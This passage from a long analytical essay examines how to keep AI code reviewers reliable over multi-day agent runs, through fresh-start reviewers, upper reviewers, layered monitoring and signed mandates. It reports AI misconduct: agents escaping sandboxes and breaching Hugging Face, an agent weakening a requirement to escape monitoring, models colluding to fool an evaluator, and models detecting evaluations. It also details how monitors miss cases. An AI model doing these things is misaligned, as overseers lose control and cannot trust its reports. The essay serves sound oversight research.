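The experiment only modestly supports using short-lived reviewers. Each review covered one short piece of work, so nothing could build up over days. In the same-session conditions, the model was also checking its own output, whereas the billing reviewer checks code it did not write. Still, the second review did poorly, which is a reason to be wary of leaving earlier verdicts in a reviewer's context.

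### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

Cursor has used fresh starts on a much larger scale. Lin reports that in its first attempts at long projects, the company gave all its agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file. The agents held up one another's work, avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

Cursor then divided the work among planners, workers and a judge. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task, ignoring the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, the judge decides whether the project should continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Lin credits this arrangement with solving most of the coordination problems and keeping any single agent from getting tunnel vision. Hundreds of workers used it to write a web browser of more than a million lines in close to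 a week. In a separate run of over three weeks, agents moved Cursor's own code from one software framework to another.

Yet Lin writes that Cursor still needs "periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision". He doesn't say which agents drifted, but the planners work continuously and he says agents occasionally run for far too long, so some evidently build up a long history before a cycle ends. Cursor also found that GPT-5.2 was better at following instructions and avoiding drift on long runs, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

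These are the company's own claims. Simon Willison, a programmer, wrote on his blog in January 2026 that the browser announcement had met scepticism, especially once people noticed that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor appeared to have fixed these problems within days. Willison then built the browser himself and was impressed that it displayed Google's home page and his own site legibly, though with obvious glitches.

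Cursor's judge is still hard to cite as a model reviewer, because Lin gives no figures for its accuracy and doesn't describe the standard it applied. Cursor had also removed a separate "integrator" agent, whose job included quality control, because it caused more delays than it prevented. The runs are good evidence that agents can make progress on a project for weeks through repeated fresh starts, but they don't show whether the judge was as strict in the third week as in the first.

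### What survives the handover

A new reviewer starts with only the information it is given. Much of the handover between Cursor's workers was the code itself, which a new agent could read. Salle and colleagues argue that losing context also matters less in most benchmarks for long tasks, because an agent's progress stays on disk and it can reread its own files. But rules about how to work often exist only in the conversation.

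The risk is greatest when each reviewer writes the instructions for the next. Suppose every rewriting keeps the billing project's test rule with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the rule survives 30 rewritings is

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

A 2 per cent chance of losing a rule at each handover would be hard to notice, but after 30 handovers the rule would have only about a 55 per cent chance of remaining. The chance that both the test rule and the deletion rule survive would be about 30 per cent. For one rule to have a 95 per cent chance of surviving all 30 handovers, each handover would have to preserve it more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

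The result is very different if each reviewer goes back to the original:

| How each reviewer receives the rule | Chance that it is present after 30 handovers |
|---|---|
| From the previous reviewer's rewriting | 55% |
| From a new summary of the original mandate | 98% |
| From an exact copy of the original mandate | 100%, unless the software fails |

If each reviewer gets a new summary of the original instructions, that summary can still leave out a rule, but the next summary is written from the full text, so the mistake affects one decision instead of all the later ones. Giving each reviewer an exact copy removes that risk. A reviewer may still misapply a rule it has been given, but it would do so no more often at the thirtieth handover than at the first.

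Real summaries seem to do much worse than 0.98. Salle and colleagues found losses that leave about two-thirds of the rules after the first summary and one-third after the tenth. If every summary had been as damaging as the first, less than 2 per cent of the rules would have survived all ten. The rules that survived the first summary were evidently more durable, and each later summary kept about 93 per cent of those remaining. This is a rough estimate, since the runs with ten summaries may have differed from those with one, and the data come from workers that ran for hours.

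*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studied instructions that users give in passing about how an agent should work. In records of real coding sessions, no summarizing method tested kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. In one example, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional emails but leaves out the user's requirement to approve deletions, and the agent then deletes ten emails without asking. The researchers propose a separate program that extracts such constraints and stores them apart from the summary. This helps when instructions are scattered through a long conversation, but a reviewer's mandate is already a separate text, so the software only has to copy it.

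Copying the mandate isn't enough, because a reviewer also needs to know what has happened. *RECAP* protects the task prompt by copying it, but each compaction replaces the summary of progress, decisions and remaining steps with a new one, so the account of the run is still rewritten every time.

Saving the full history in a file doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the worker agent where to find the file, task scores did not improve, and one model's score on a benchmark of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured task performance, not memory for rules, but the result suggests that software should put the essential text in the reviewer's context instead of relying on the reviewer to look it up.

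It also matters who prepares the handover. Auto-review's software assembles the transcript, so the worker doesn't choose what to include. However, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* reports that when the worker's session has been compacted, Auto-review receives the full transcript of the compacted session. That transcript presumably begins with the worker's own summary. If the summary omitted a user's request to keep a certain table, the reviewer might have no way to know about the request.

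Agents can weaken a requirement without dropping it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which an agent softened a firm requirement to "as appropriate" when it handed a job to another agent. A handover between reviewers can fail the same way if "reject any change without a test" becomes "require tests as appropriate". The new reviewer would then accept the tax-table change while following its instructions faithfully.

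When OpenAI disclosed the case, it said it had also given Auto-review more specific instructions. A fresh reviewer that reads its mandate from a central file would apply this authorised revision at the next decision. A reviewer with a long memory would read the new instructions alongside the verdicts it had reached under the old ones. The project lead's 24-hour allowance for tax-table tests should therefore go into the mandate. If the lead mentions it only in conversation with one short-lived reviewer, the next one will reject a change that the lead has already allowed.

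## Set further reviewers above the reviewer

A reviewer can have an exact copy of its mandate and still misapply it. The project lead could catch this by rereading every verdict in the billing migration, but that would take almost as long as reviewing the changes directly. The third approach gives this job to an upper reviewer, another AI that checks the reviewer's judgements. On the evening of day six, it would receive the mandate, the tax-table change and the reviewer's acceptance. It would find that the change had no test and that the lead had not relaxed the rule, so it would reopen the case and tell the lead.

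This check is easier than the original review, because the upper reviewer doesn't need to understand the tax tables or weigh the worker's explanations. It does need the current mandate, including any allowance the lead has made. To prevent the loss of the old customer table, it would also have to look at more than one verdict at a time, because each of the three acceptances that led to the loss was correct under the mandate.

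### Origins in training

Researchers first proposed stacking AI helpers as a way to train models for work that people can't judge unaided. In ordinary reward modelling, people judge a model's outputs, another model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use the predictions as the reward in training. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a recursive version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. To train an agent to write a novel, for example, developers would first train helpers that summarise the plot or check it for contradictions, and people would use these helpers to judge the novel. Each helper's task is easier than writing the novel, so people can judge its work directly or with still simpler helpers.

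Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described a related method, iterated amplification, in the same year. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer by itself, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. The researchers tried this on small algorithmic problems.

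Both methods take their standard from people and use AI to help people judge more than they could alone. Both also depend on being able to break a hard judgement into easier ones. But they are ways to train a model, and neither deals with a reviewer whose judgement changes during a run.

### A coordinator over specialist reviewers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a layered system in daily use. Engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, often waited hours for the first review of a merge request (a proposed change to shared code). The company tried several existing AI review tools but found them too inflexible for its size. It then gave a single model the proposed change and a rough prompt, but the model produced many vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that didn't exist.

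Cloudflare's present system starts up to seven specialist reviewers for each merge request. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and the company's engineering rules. Each specialist has its own session and prompt, and can read source files and search the code as it sees fit. It returns its findings in a fixed format to a coordinator, another AI agent. The coordinator removes duplicates, judges how serious each problem is, and posts a single comment. The system can block a merge if it finds a serious fault. Cloudflare has used it on tens of thousands of merge requests and calls its accuracy impressive.

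In the billing project, one specialist could check for tests and another for deletions, while a coordinator judged their objections. If a specialist became too strict, the coordinator could dismiss its trivial complaints. The coordinator would help less if a specialist became too lenient. For example, if the test specialist reported nothing about the tax-table change, the coordinator would have no objection to judge. It might notice the missing test itself, but then it would be doing the specialist's job.

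Cloudflare's coordinator also doesn't see which tools the specialists use, so it may not be able to tell a specialist that searched the code and found nothing from one that hardly looked.

If Cloudflare's system can't fetch a template at the start, the review continues without it, whereas a failed connection to the code host stops the job. A company that loaded its reviewers' mandates this way should also stop the job when a mandate is missing, because a specialist without the test rule would probably accept the tax-table change and the coordinator would have no reason to object. Cloudflare can also change the model behind any one specialist from a central service, which could alter the specialist's verdicts while its instructions stay the same.

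The specialists review one merge request at a time, so their record doesn't show how a coordinator would perform over a ten-day run.

### OpenAI's layers

The monitoring system that OpenAI described on 29 October 2026 watches agents while they work. It begins with cheap checks on a lot of activity and uses more computing power on the cases that look suspicious. According to NDTV Profit, the layers divide the work as follows:

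| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The worker's internal activity | Flags possible misconduct, at the price of some false alarms |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and manipulated evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | Transcripts from all the worker's context windows | Reconstructs the order of events and can run code to examine evidence |
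| 3: automated investigation | Transcripts, network logs, system data and earlier incidents | Decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI's security investigators look for incidents that may need a quick response, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, while separate alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, presents monitoring as part of "defense in depth", in which other safeguards can still help if one fails.

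OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes have cleared to the next layer. This is a useful precaution for any reviewer that might become too lenient, because an upper reviewer that sees only flagged cases can correct false alarms but never sees what the reviewer below missed.

Suppose an upper reviewer in the billing project re-examined a random 5 per cent of the changes that the reviewer had accepted. If the reviewer had wrongly accepted $k$ changes, the chance that at least one of them would be in the sample is

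$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This comes to 51 per cent after 14 wrong acceptances and 90 per cent after 45. A sample of this size would therefore detect slow drift late, and a larger sample would be justified for changes that nobody can undo.

OpenAI sends its frontier training runs and internal Codex sessions directly to the model-based reviewer, without using the probes. According to NDTV Profit, the investigative agent is used when that reviewer flags something. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal cases that the reviewer wrongly cleared.

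To test the system, OpenAI replayed the records of an earlier incident in which its agents escaped their sandbox and later breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the breach occurred in the records, which is encouraging. But OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors during the original incident, according to a company statement reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*, so the replay compares layered monitoring with no such monitoring. It shows little about how much the upper layers add to a single reviewer.

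The system also performed well in September, when a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. Both cases show how quickly the system detects a worker's misconduct, but not whether the model-based reviewer would judge the same behaviour the same way after several days on one run.

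The upper layers are designed mainly to check the worker again with more evidence. This can correct a particular verdict, but it doesn't reveal whether the reviewer's standard has changed. OpenAI's alignment reviewers do compare reports across cases to find recurring failures. An upper reviewer in the billing project could similarly compare how the first reviewer treated untested changes on day one and day six.

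### Contests between overseers and stronger models

Upper reviewers may also have to oversee models more capable than themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a weaker AI succeeds at this and whether a chain of overseers does better. They had language models play four games. In each game a "Guard" tried to keep control and a "Houdini" tried to defeat it:

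- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent before it eliminates too many of them.
- In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters who defend opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates the events and decides who won.

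Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings, the type of rating used in chess. One measures its skill as a Guard and the other its skill as a Houdini, and both come from the win rates between every pair of models. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50 per cent chance, and a Guard 400 points behind has a chance of about 9 per cent.

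They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. For their formula, they assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard.

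In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues calculate the overall probability of success by multiplying the probabilities for each step.

Take a Houdini that is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, and suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The benefit of extra steps then depends on how much the game favours a Guard over a Houdini of the same ability. Their formula gives these chances of success:

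| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| 400 points | 36% | 49% | 50% |

In the middle row, a single Guard is 300 points behind the Houdini in the game and wins 15 per cent of the time. With one model in between, each Guard is 50 points behind and wins 43 per cent of the time, so both win 18 per cent of the time. A third step makes each contest easier for the Guard, but it also adds another chance of failure, which outweighs the benefit. If the game gives the Guard no advantage, a single step is best.

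Engels and colleagues also estimated the success rate for each of their games, using the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. Backdoor Code is closest to the billing project, and its 10 per cent is a poor result for oversight. But in that game the worker is much more capable than its overseer and is trying to deceive it. A billing reviewer need not be weaker than the worker, and a worker can write "tests to follow" without trying to deceive anyone. Engels and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-4o, and made them adversarial by prompting, not by training.

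The four games measure skill in short contests and don't test whether a Guard changes over days. The paper discusses time only in a closing suggestion about oversight at regular intervals. If the chance of failure is $p$ in each interval, the chance of no failure after $n$ intervals is $(1-p)^n$. With a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure each day, the billing project would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten days safely. This assumes that the reviewer is as reliable on day ten as on day one. If drift raised the daily risk by one percentage point each day, from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance would fall to about 57 per cent.

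### Shared blind spots

Nested oversight fails if any step fails, but a company can let either of two reviewers stop a change, so that a bad change gets through only if both miss it. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad changes and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of bad changes. Engels and colleagues warn that, in practice, steps of oversight may depend on one another, and two reviewers may well struggle with the same cases.

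If both reviewers have the same miss rate $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the chance that both miss a bad change is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a bad change is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. Among 1,000 bad changes, about 55 would get past both reviewers, instead of the 10 expected if their misses were independent. If the first reviewer misses a bad change, the second has a 55 per cent chance of missing it too.

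A less capable second reviewer can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad changes and the second independently misses 20 per cent, only 2 per cent get past both.

These sums apply only if the second reviewer examines everything. The result is very different if it sees only the changes that the first has flagged and can clear them:

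| Arrangement | Bad changes missed, independent misses | Bad changes missed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop a change | 1% | 5.5% |
| The second sees only what the first flags, and both must object | 19% | 14.5% |

In the last arrangement, the upper reviewer adds misses of its own. The arrangement can still be worthwhile, because fewer false alarms reach a person, and an investigator with better evidence may miss much less than 10 per cent. But to guard against a reviewer growing lenient, a company needs the upper reviewer to examine at least some accepted changes.

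The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In a simulated security exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which the related GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19 per cent of the records when it saw only GPT-6 Astra's actions, and in 51 per cent when it also saw that model's full written reasoning.

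According to Exame, OpenAI's system card, its published account of the model, doesn't explain this difference or give the number of records compared. The test had one reviewer judge recorded behaviour, so it doesn't measure correlation between reviewers or change over time. But it suggests that a worker's explanations can make a related model less reliable. An upper reviewer that reads the same explanations could make the same mistakes. Anthropic also found shared weaknesses in Project Vend, an experiment in which one AI managed another that ran a small shop.

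Using a model from another developer is one way to reduce the overlap. At OpenAI's request, the institute temporarily used only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and it says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Giving an upper reviewer different evidence may help as much as using a different model. OpenAI's last automated layer compares what an agent wrote with network logs that the agent didn't write. In the billing project, an upper reviewer could check the test system's log for a tax-table test instead of reading the first reviewer's reasons for expecting one. I expect this to catch more than having another model read the same transcript.

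The overlap may also grow during a run. If the upper reviewer reads the first reviewer's reasons every day, it will see the line "this team adds tests later" as often as the first reviewer does, and may come to accept it too. Using a new upper reviewer for each check, and giving it only the rule, the change and the test log, would avoid that exposure.

### Who monitors the monitor

If an upper reviewer is added, someone still has to decide whether it is reliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. Hall and Thompson recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them, and then had to ask how far it could trust that AI's account of what the agents had done.

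Economists studied the same regress in human organisations. In 1986, Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* analysed collusion in a firm with an owner, a supervisor and an employee. The employee knows how hard a job is, but the owner doesn't. If the job is easy, the employee can call it hard and collect, say, an extra $10,000. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easy, and can hide that proof but not forge it.

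The employee would pay the supervisor up to $10,000 to hide the proof, so the owner has to offer the supervisor at least as much for producing it. Tirole showed that contracts that prevent such deals can serve the owner as well as any others. The owner still has to pay for honest supervision, but can pay less by reducing what the employee would gain from a cover-up.

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) considers a supervisor who may not bother to check on an employee. Checking takes effort, and nobody else knows whether the supervisor has done it. If the employee always works, the supervisor can report "working" every day without checking and always be right. But once the supervisor stops checking, the employee has no reason to work.

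Rahman's solution gives the supervisor something to find:

1. The owner secretly tells the employee what to do each day. The instruction is usually to work, but on a few random days it is to slack off.
2. The supervisor, who doesn't know the instruction, decides whether to look and then reports what the employee did.
3. The owner pays the supervisor a bonus only if the report matches the instruction.
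4. On days when the instruction was to work, the employee's pay depends on a report of "working". On the other days it doesn't depend on the report.

Suppose looking costs the supervisor $1 in effort and the employee slacks off on 5 per cent of days. With a bonus of $B$ dollars, a supervisor who always reports "working" without looking earns $0.95B$ on average. One who looks earns $B - 1$. Looking pays better if $0.05B$ is more than 1, so the bonus must exceed $20. If the employee slacks off on only 1 per cent of days, the bonus must exceed $100. The owner can therefore get the employee to work nearly every day, but the bonus must grow as the slacking becomes rarer.

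This avoids an endless chain of supervisors, because the owner already knows what a correct report should say. It works only while the instruction stays secret. If the employee reveals it, the supervisor can give the right report without checking the employee's work.

An AI reviewer receives no pay, so neither scheme applies unchanged. A worker can't offer it $10,000, but if training rewards both AIs for finishing the migration, they share an interest without making any bargain. Tirole's analysis suggests removing that shared interest, for instance by rewarding the reviewer in training for correct verdicts even when they delay the project. Engels and colleagues also mention that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive their judge, though they didn't test this.

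Tirole's assumption about proof doesn't hold for a language model, which can write that a test exists when it doesn't. The software can come close to restoring that assumption by requiring the reviewer to name the test and then checking the log to see whether the test ran.

The reviewer's equivalent of Rahman's bonus also has to come during training, when developers can reward it for verdicts that match known answers. The model normally doesn't learn from rewards during the migration, so a secret test can't motivate it as a bonus motivates a supervisor. The test can still serve the purpose of planted cases, which is to show the lead that the reviewer has become unreliable, and the lead can then restart or replace it.

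Secrecy may be hard to maintain with AI. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions examined from real use of Codex. A reviewer that recognised its tests could apply the mandate strictly to them and leniently to everything else, like a supervisor who had learned the owner's instruction.

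Most of the billing reviewer's decisions will have no answer prepared in advance. If an upper reviewer disagrees with one of them, the lead has two conflicting opinions and still has to find out which is right.

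## Leave the final say to people and to records no model can rewrite

When two AI reviewers disagree about the tax-table change, the test system's log can settle the matter, because it records whether a tax-table test ran and neither reviewer can change it. Asking a third model would only add another opinion. In the fourth approach, models may do most of the reviewing, but the last check is a fixed program, a record that no model can alter, or a person.

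### Ordinary logs and access control

Simon Willison, the programmer who tried out Cursor's browser, is sceptical of using AI to watch AI. According to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, he warns that an agent doing something malicious may try to deceive an AI it suspects of watching it. He cites the Hugging Face incident, in which models worked together to fool an AI evaluating them.

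Willison would rather log an agent's actions in detail and analyse the logs with conventional software. He argues that much of what went wrong was a failure of basic security, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its agents' network traffic closely enough. Investors are still funding AI monitoring. Begeek's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the start-up funder Y Combinator has backed 106 companies in AI observability.

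In the billing project, a short database query could list every table deleted during the run, with the account that deleted it and any approval from the lead. The query would apply the same test on day six as on day one, and the worker's explanations would have no effect on it.

But a query finds only what somebody thought to look for. Having an AI read the full record, as the Hugging Face investigators did, doesn't entirely solve this. In Robin Sloan's *digital pantograph*, the writer objects that when an AI reads documents for you, you get answers to your questions but miss the new questions that reading them yourself would give you. Full logs are also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that a bank would face impractical costs if it recorded every model call, reasoning step and tool use. A log of database changes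 and test results would be much smaller and would cover both of the billing reviewer's main rules.

Logs also show a deletion only after it has happened. Preventing one takes access control. Avery Pennarun, who runs the private-networking software company Tailscale, says that little about these incidents is new to security specialists. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks companies should control agents on the same principles as ordinary users' access to a network. In Biometric Update's *AI agents and how to govern them*, he complains that security teams have to approve AI systems "without clear attribution, consistent controls, or audit trails".

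An agent can have the same kind of account as a new employee on the billing team, one that can read some tables and change others, with its actions logged by the system. Network World's *Tailscale expands from VPN into a full connectivity platform* describes how Tailscale's products give an agent its own identity on the network. A company can then grant the agent access to a particular database for a limited time, and the software logs each session.

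Pennarun's company, Tailscale, sells these products, and it doesn't reject AI monitors. According to Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers*, Tailscale and Apollo are adding Apollo's monitor, Watcher, to the gateway that connects Tailscale customers' agents to AI models.

Access control also depends on how carefully people set it up. In a July 2026 post, Tailscale explains how an agent in the Hugging Face incident took control of a server and read a store of 136 keys. One was a genuine Tailscale key, which the agent used to add 181 machines to Hugging Face's private network. Tailscale recommends using keys that expire quickly, or using a separate program, called a proxy, to add the key to each request so that the agent never sees it. The company acknowledges that "when security requires work, people don't do it," and that short-lived keys take a lot of effort to set up and maintain.

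*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known methods would have prevented the attack, but argues that controlling more capable agents will take more research.

### A model that can only propose

Access control limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't keep the agent to its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) therefore moves the goal out of the model as well. The agent plays interactive games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and has to discover their rules. A conventional program called the Executive stores the agent's goals, plan and everything it has established about the game. One model component interprets changes in the game, another suggests goals, theories and experiments, and a third chooses actions.

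Suppose a model thinks that clicking a blue square will open a gate. The idea has to go through these steps:

1. The model submits the theory and a prediction in a fixed format, using only the types of entry that the Executive allows.
2. The Executive checks the format and logs the prediction before the agent acts.
3. The agent clicks the square, and the Executive compares the game before and after.
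4. If the gate has opened as predicted, the Executive marks the theory as tested. If not, it can downgrade the theory, but the failed prediction stays in the log.

The Executive adds to its records and never overwrites them. It counts a goal as achieved only when the logged events meet a set condition, so a model can't complete a task just by saying it has finished. Code manages the plan in a separate store, so the agent doesn't depend on the model's attention to retain it.

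Arjmandi also built in checks on the experiment itself. A run doesn't count if the Executive has to reject more than a quarter of any component's entries, or if the models too rarely repeat made-up entries planted in each part of their input. Four of the first eight runs failed such checks, and each failure exposed a real defect.

The experiments consisted of 52 runs of 200 to 400 actions each. The main comparison used one game, with three runs per condition. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the plan store. Without the store, it abandoned the plan at essentially every step in the two runs where Arjmandi could measure this.

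This comparison shows that the store kept the agent's actions on the plan, but it doesn't show that a model forgets a goal it has been given. To score the runs without the store, the Executive worked out what plan the full system would have followed but didn't show it to the model, so the model could hardly have followed it.

The agent also completed no levels in any of the 52 runs, with or without the store. Keeping to a plan doesn't help if the plan is wrong, and a reviewer that perfectly enforces a poor mandate will still let bad changes through.

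Fixed programs can also have faults. An early bug in the Executive credited 96 clicks in one run to the wrong object, which made the agent appear to drift. Arjmandi found the bug by checking the records and corrected it the same day.

The design may not need an expensive model. At first, a small model had more than half its entries rejected, but the rejection rate fell to zero after Arjmandi added worked examples to its instructions.

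All of these runs tested a worker over a few hundred actions, so they provide little direct evidence about how a reviewer would behave over ten days. The division of authority between model and program is more useful for the billing project.

### A mandate the reviewer can read but not edit

The billing project's mandate could be stored in a file that neither the worker nor the reviewer has permission to change. Before each decision, the software would copy the mandate word for word into the reviewer's input.

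The lead would approve each new version with a digital signature, a code that the lead's computer calculates from the text and a private key. The software can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one character. The signed text also needs a version number, so that nobody can reuse an older signed mandate.

The lead's 24-hour allowance for tax-table tests would then become version two, signed on day five. The worker's remark that the lead would surely agree is unsigned, so it would not change the instructions. Anyone investigating the day-six acceptance could use the signed versions to tell drift from an authorised revision.

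The lead has to keep the private key out of the agents' reach, for example on a separate device. If the key were in a store like the one at Hugging Face, a worker that broke in could sign new rules in the lead's name.

The database can enforce the deletion rule. Neither AI's account would have permission to delete a table. A small program would hold the only key that allows deletion, and would use it only with the lead's signed approval for that table. The reviewer could still recommend deletions.

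This could save the old customer table even if every reviewer accepted the three changes that put it at risk, because the program would stop the archive from deleting the table and ask the lead first. But the control must cover the archive as well as the main database. Many storage systems delete expired files automatically, so the lead should also lock a minimum storage period. The worker's attempt on day four to cut the storage period to three days would then fail immediately.

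Software can also run the tests and block any change that doesn't include a test. A worker could get around this rule by writing a test that checks nothing. For a bug fix, a stricter program would check that the new test fails on the old code and passes on the new. The program can also put deliberate errors into the code and count how many the tests catch, a method called mutation testing. Much of a migration should leave results unchanged, so for those changes the program can instead compare the invoices that the old and new systems produce from the same data.

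Arjmandi's logged predictions could help here too. Before accepting the rounding change, the reviewer might predict that no invoice in a sample of 1,000 will change by more than one cent. The software would log the prediction, run the change on a copy of the data, and compare the result with the prediction. One wrong prediction wouldn't prove drift, but over ten days the lead could use the log to measure the reviewer's accuracy without relying on the reviewer's own account.

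Other parts of the mandate resist this treatment:

| Part of the mandate | What a fixed program can check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reject changes without a test | Whether a test ran, passed and catches deliberate errors | Whether it covers the tax rules that matter |
| Refer deletions to the lead | Whether the lead signed an approval for this table | Whether the deletion is wise, and whether another change would make the data unusable |
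| Allow 24 hours for tax-table tests | Which table changed and how much time has passed | Whether the risk is acceptable in the meantime |
| Report to the lead | Whether each required referral arrived | Whether an unusual change deserves a referral that no rule requires |

*The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026) recommends a similar combination of explicit boundaries, mechanical checks and focused human review for code that agents write. The reviewer can still drift on everything in the right-hand column, but it can no longer waive the test rule, even if the worker has been reliable all week.

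Fixed rules also stop harmless actions. The deletion rule would send the lead a request to remove an empty temporary table as well as one to remove the customer table. If many such requests arrive, the lead may be tempted to approve a whole category at once, like the OpenAI staff who allowed every command beginning with "python".

### People lose vigilance too

A person's standard can slip within an hour. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, which grew out of wartime concern about radar operators who missed signals. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step per second, and had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did 12 times each half hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour, and between 26 and 28 per cent in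 each of the next three. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided this decline.

The lead instead checks the work of a system that is usually right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

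Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported one of the experiments behind this conclusion in 1993. In 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught most failures even when the reliability was constant.

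This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the lead to notice drift. After a reviewer has followed its instructions correctly for five days, the lead has good reason to pay less attention on the sixth. The lead also has other work, and complacency appeared under that condition.

Parasuraman and Manzey describe two mistakes people make with automated advice. People overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it, or they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The lead could make the first mistake if the reviewer said nothing about the archive job, and the second if it recommended deleting the customer table.

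These experiments lasted a few hours at most and used dials and simulators rather than AI agents. But people who monitor computer systems for a living have similar difficulties. Srikumar and Nguyen write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Approval fatigue was also one of OpenAI's reasons for building Auto-review.

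People aren't always available either. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring alerts outside frontier training reach the responsible staff only during working hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off.

Human review also takes time. In Pennarun's *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), an AI writes code in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes 5 hours to review it. If the billing worker had to wait that long for each of ten deletions, one after another, it would lose 50 hours of a ten-day run.

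The lead should therefore save their attention for the decisions that most need it. At one minute each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions would take a person 12 hours to review, while the 7 that Auto-review refused would take 7 minutes. But a reviewer that had become too lenient would refuse very little, so fixed rules should send permanent deletions and changes to the mandate to the lead whatever the reviewer decides.

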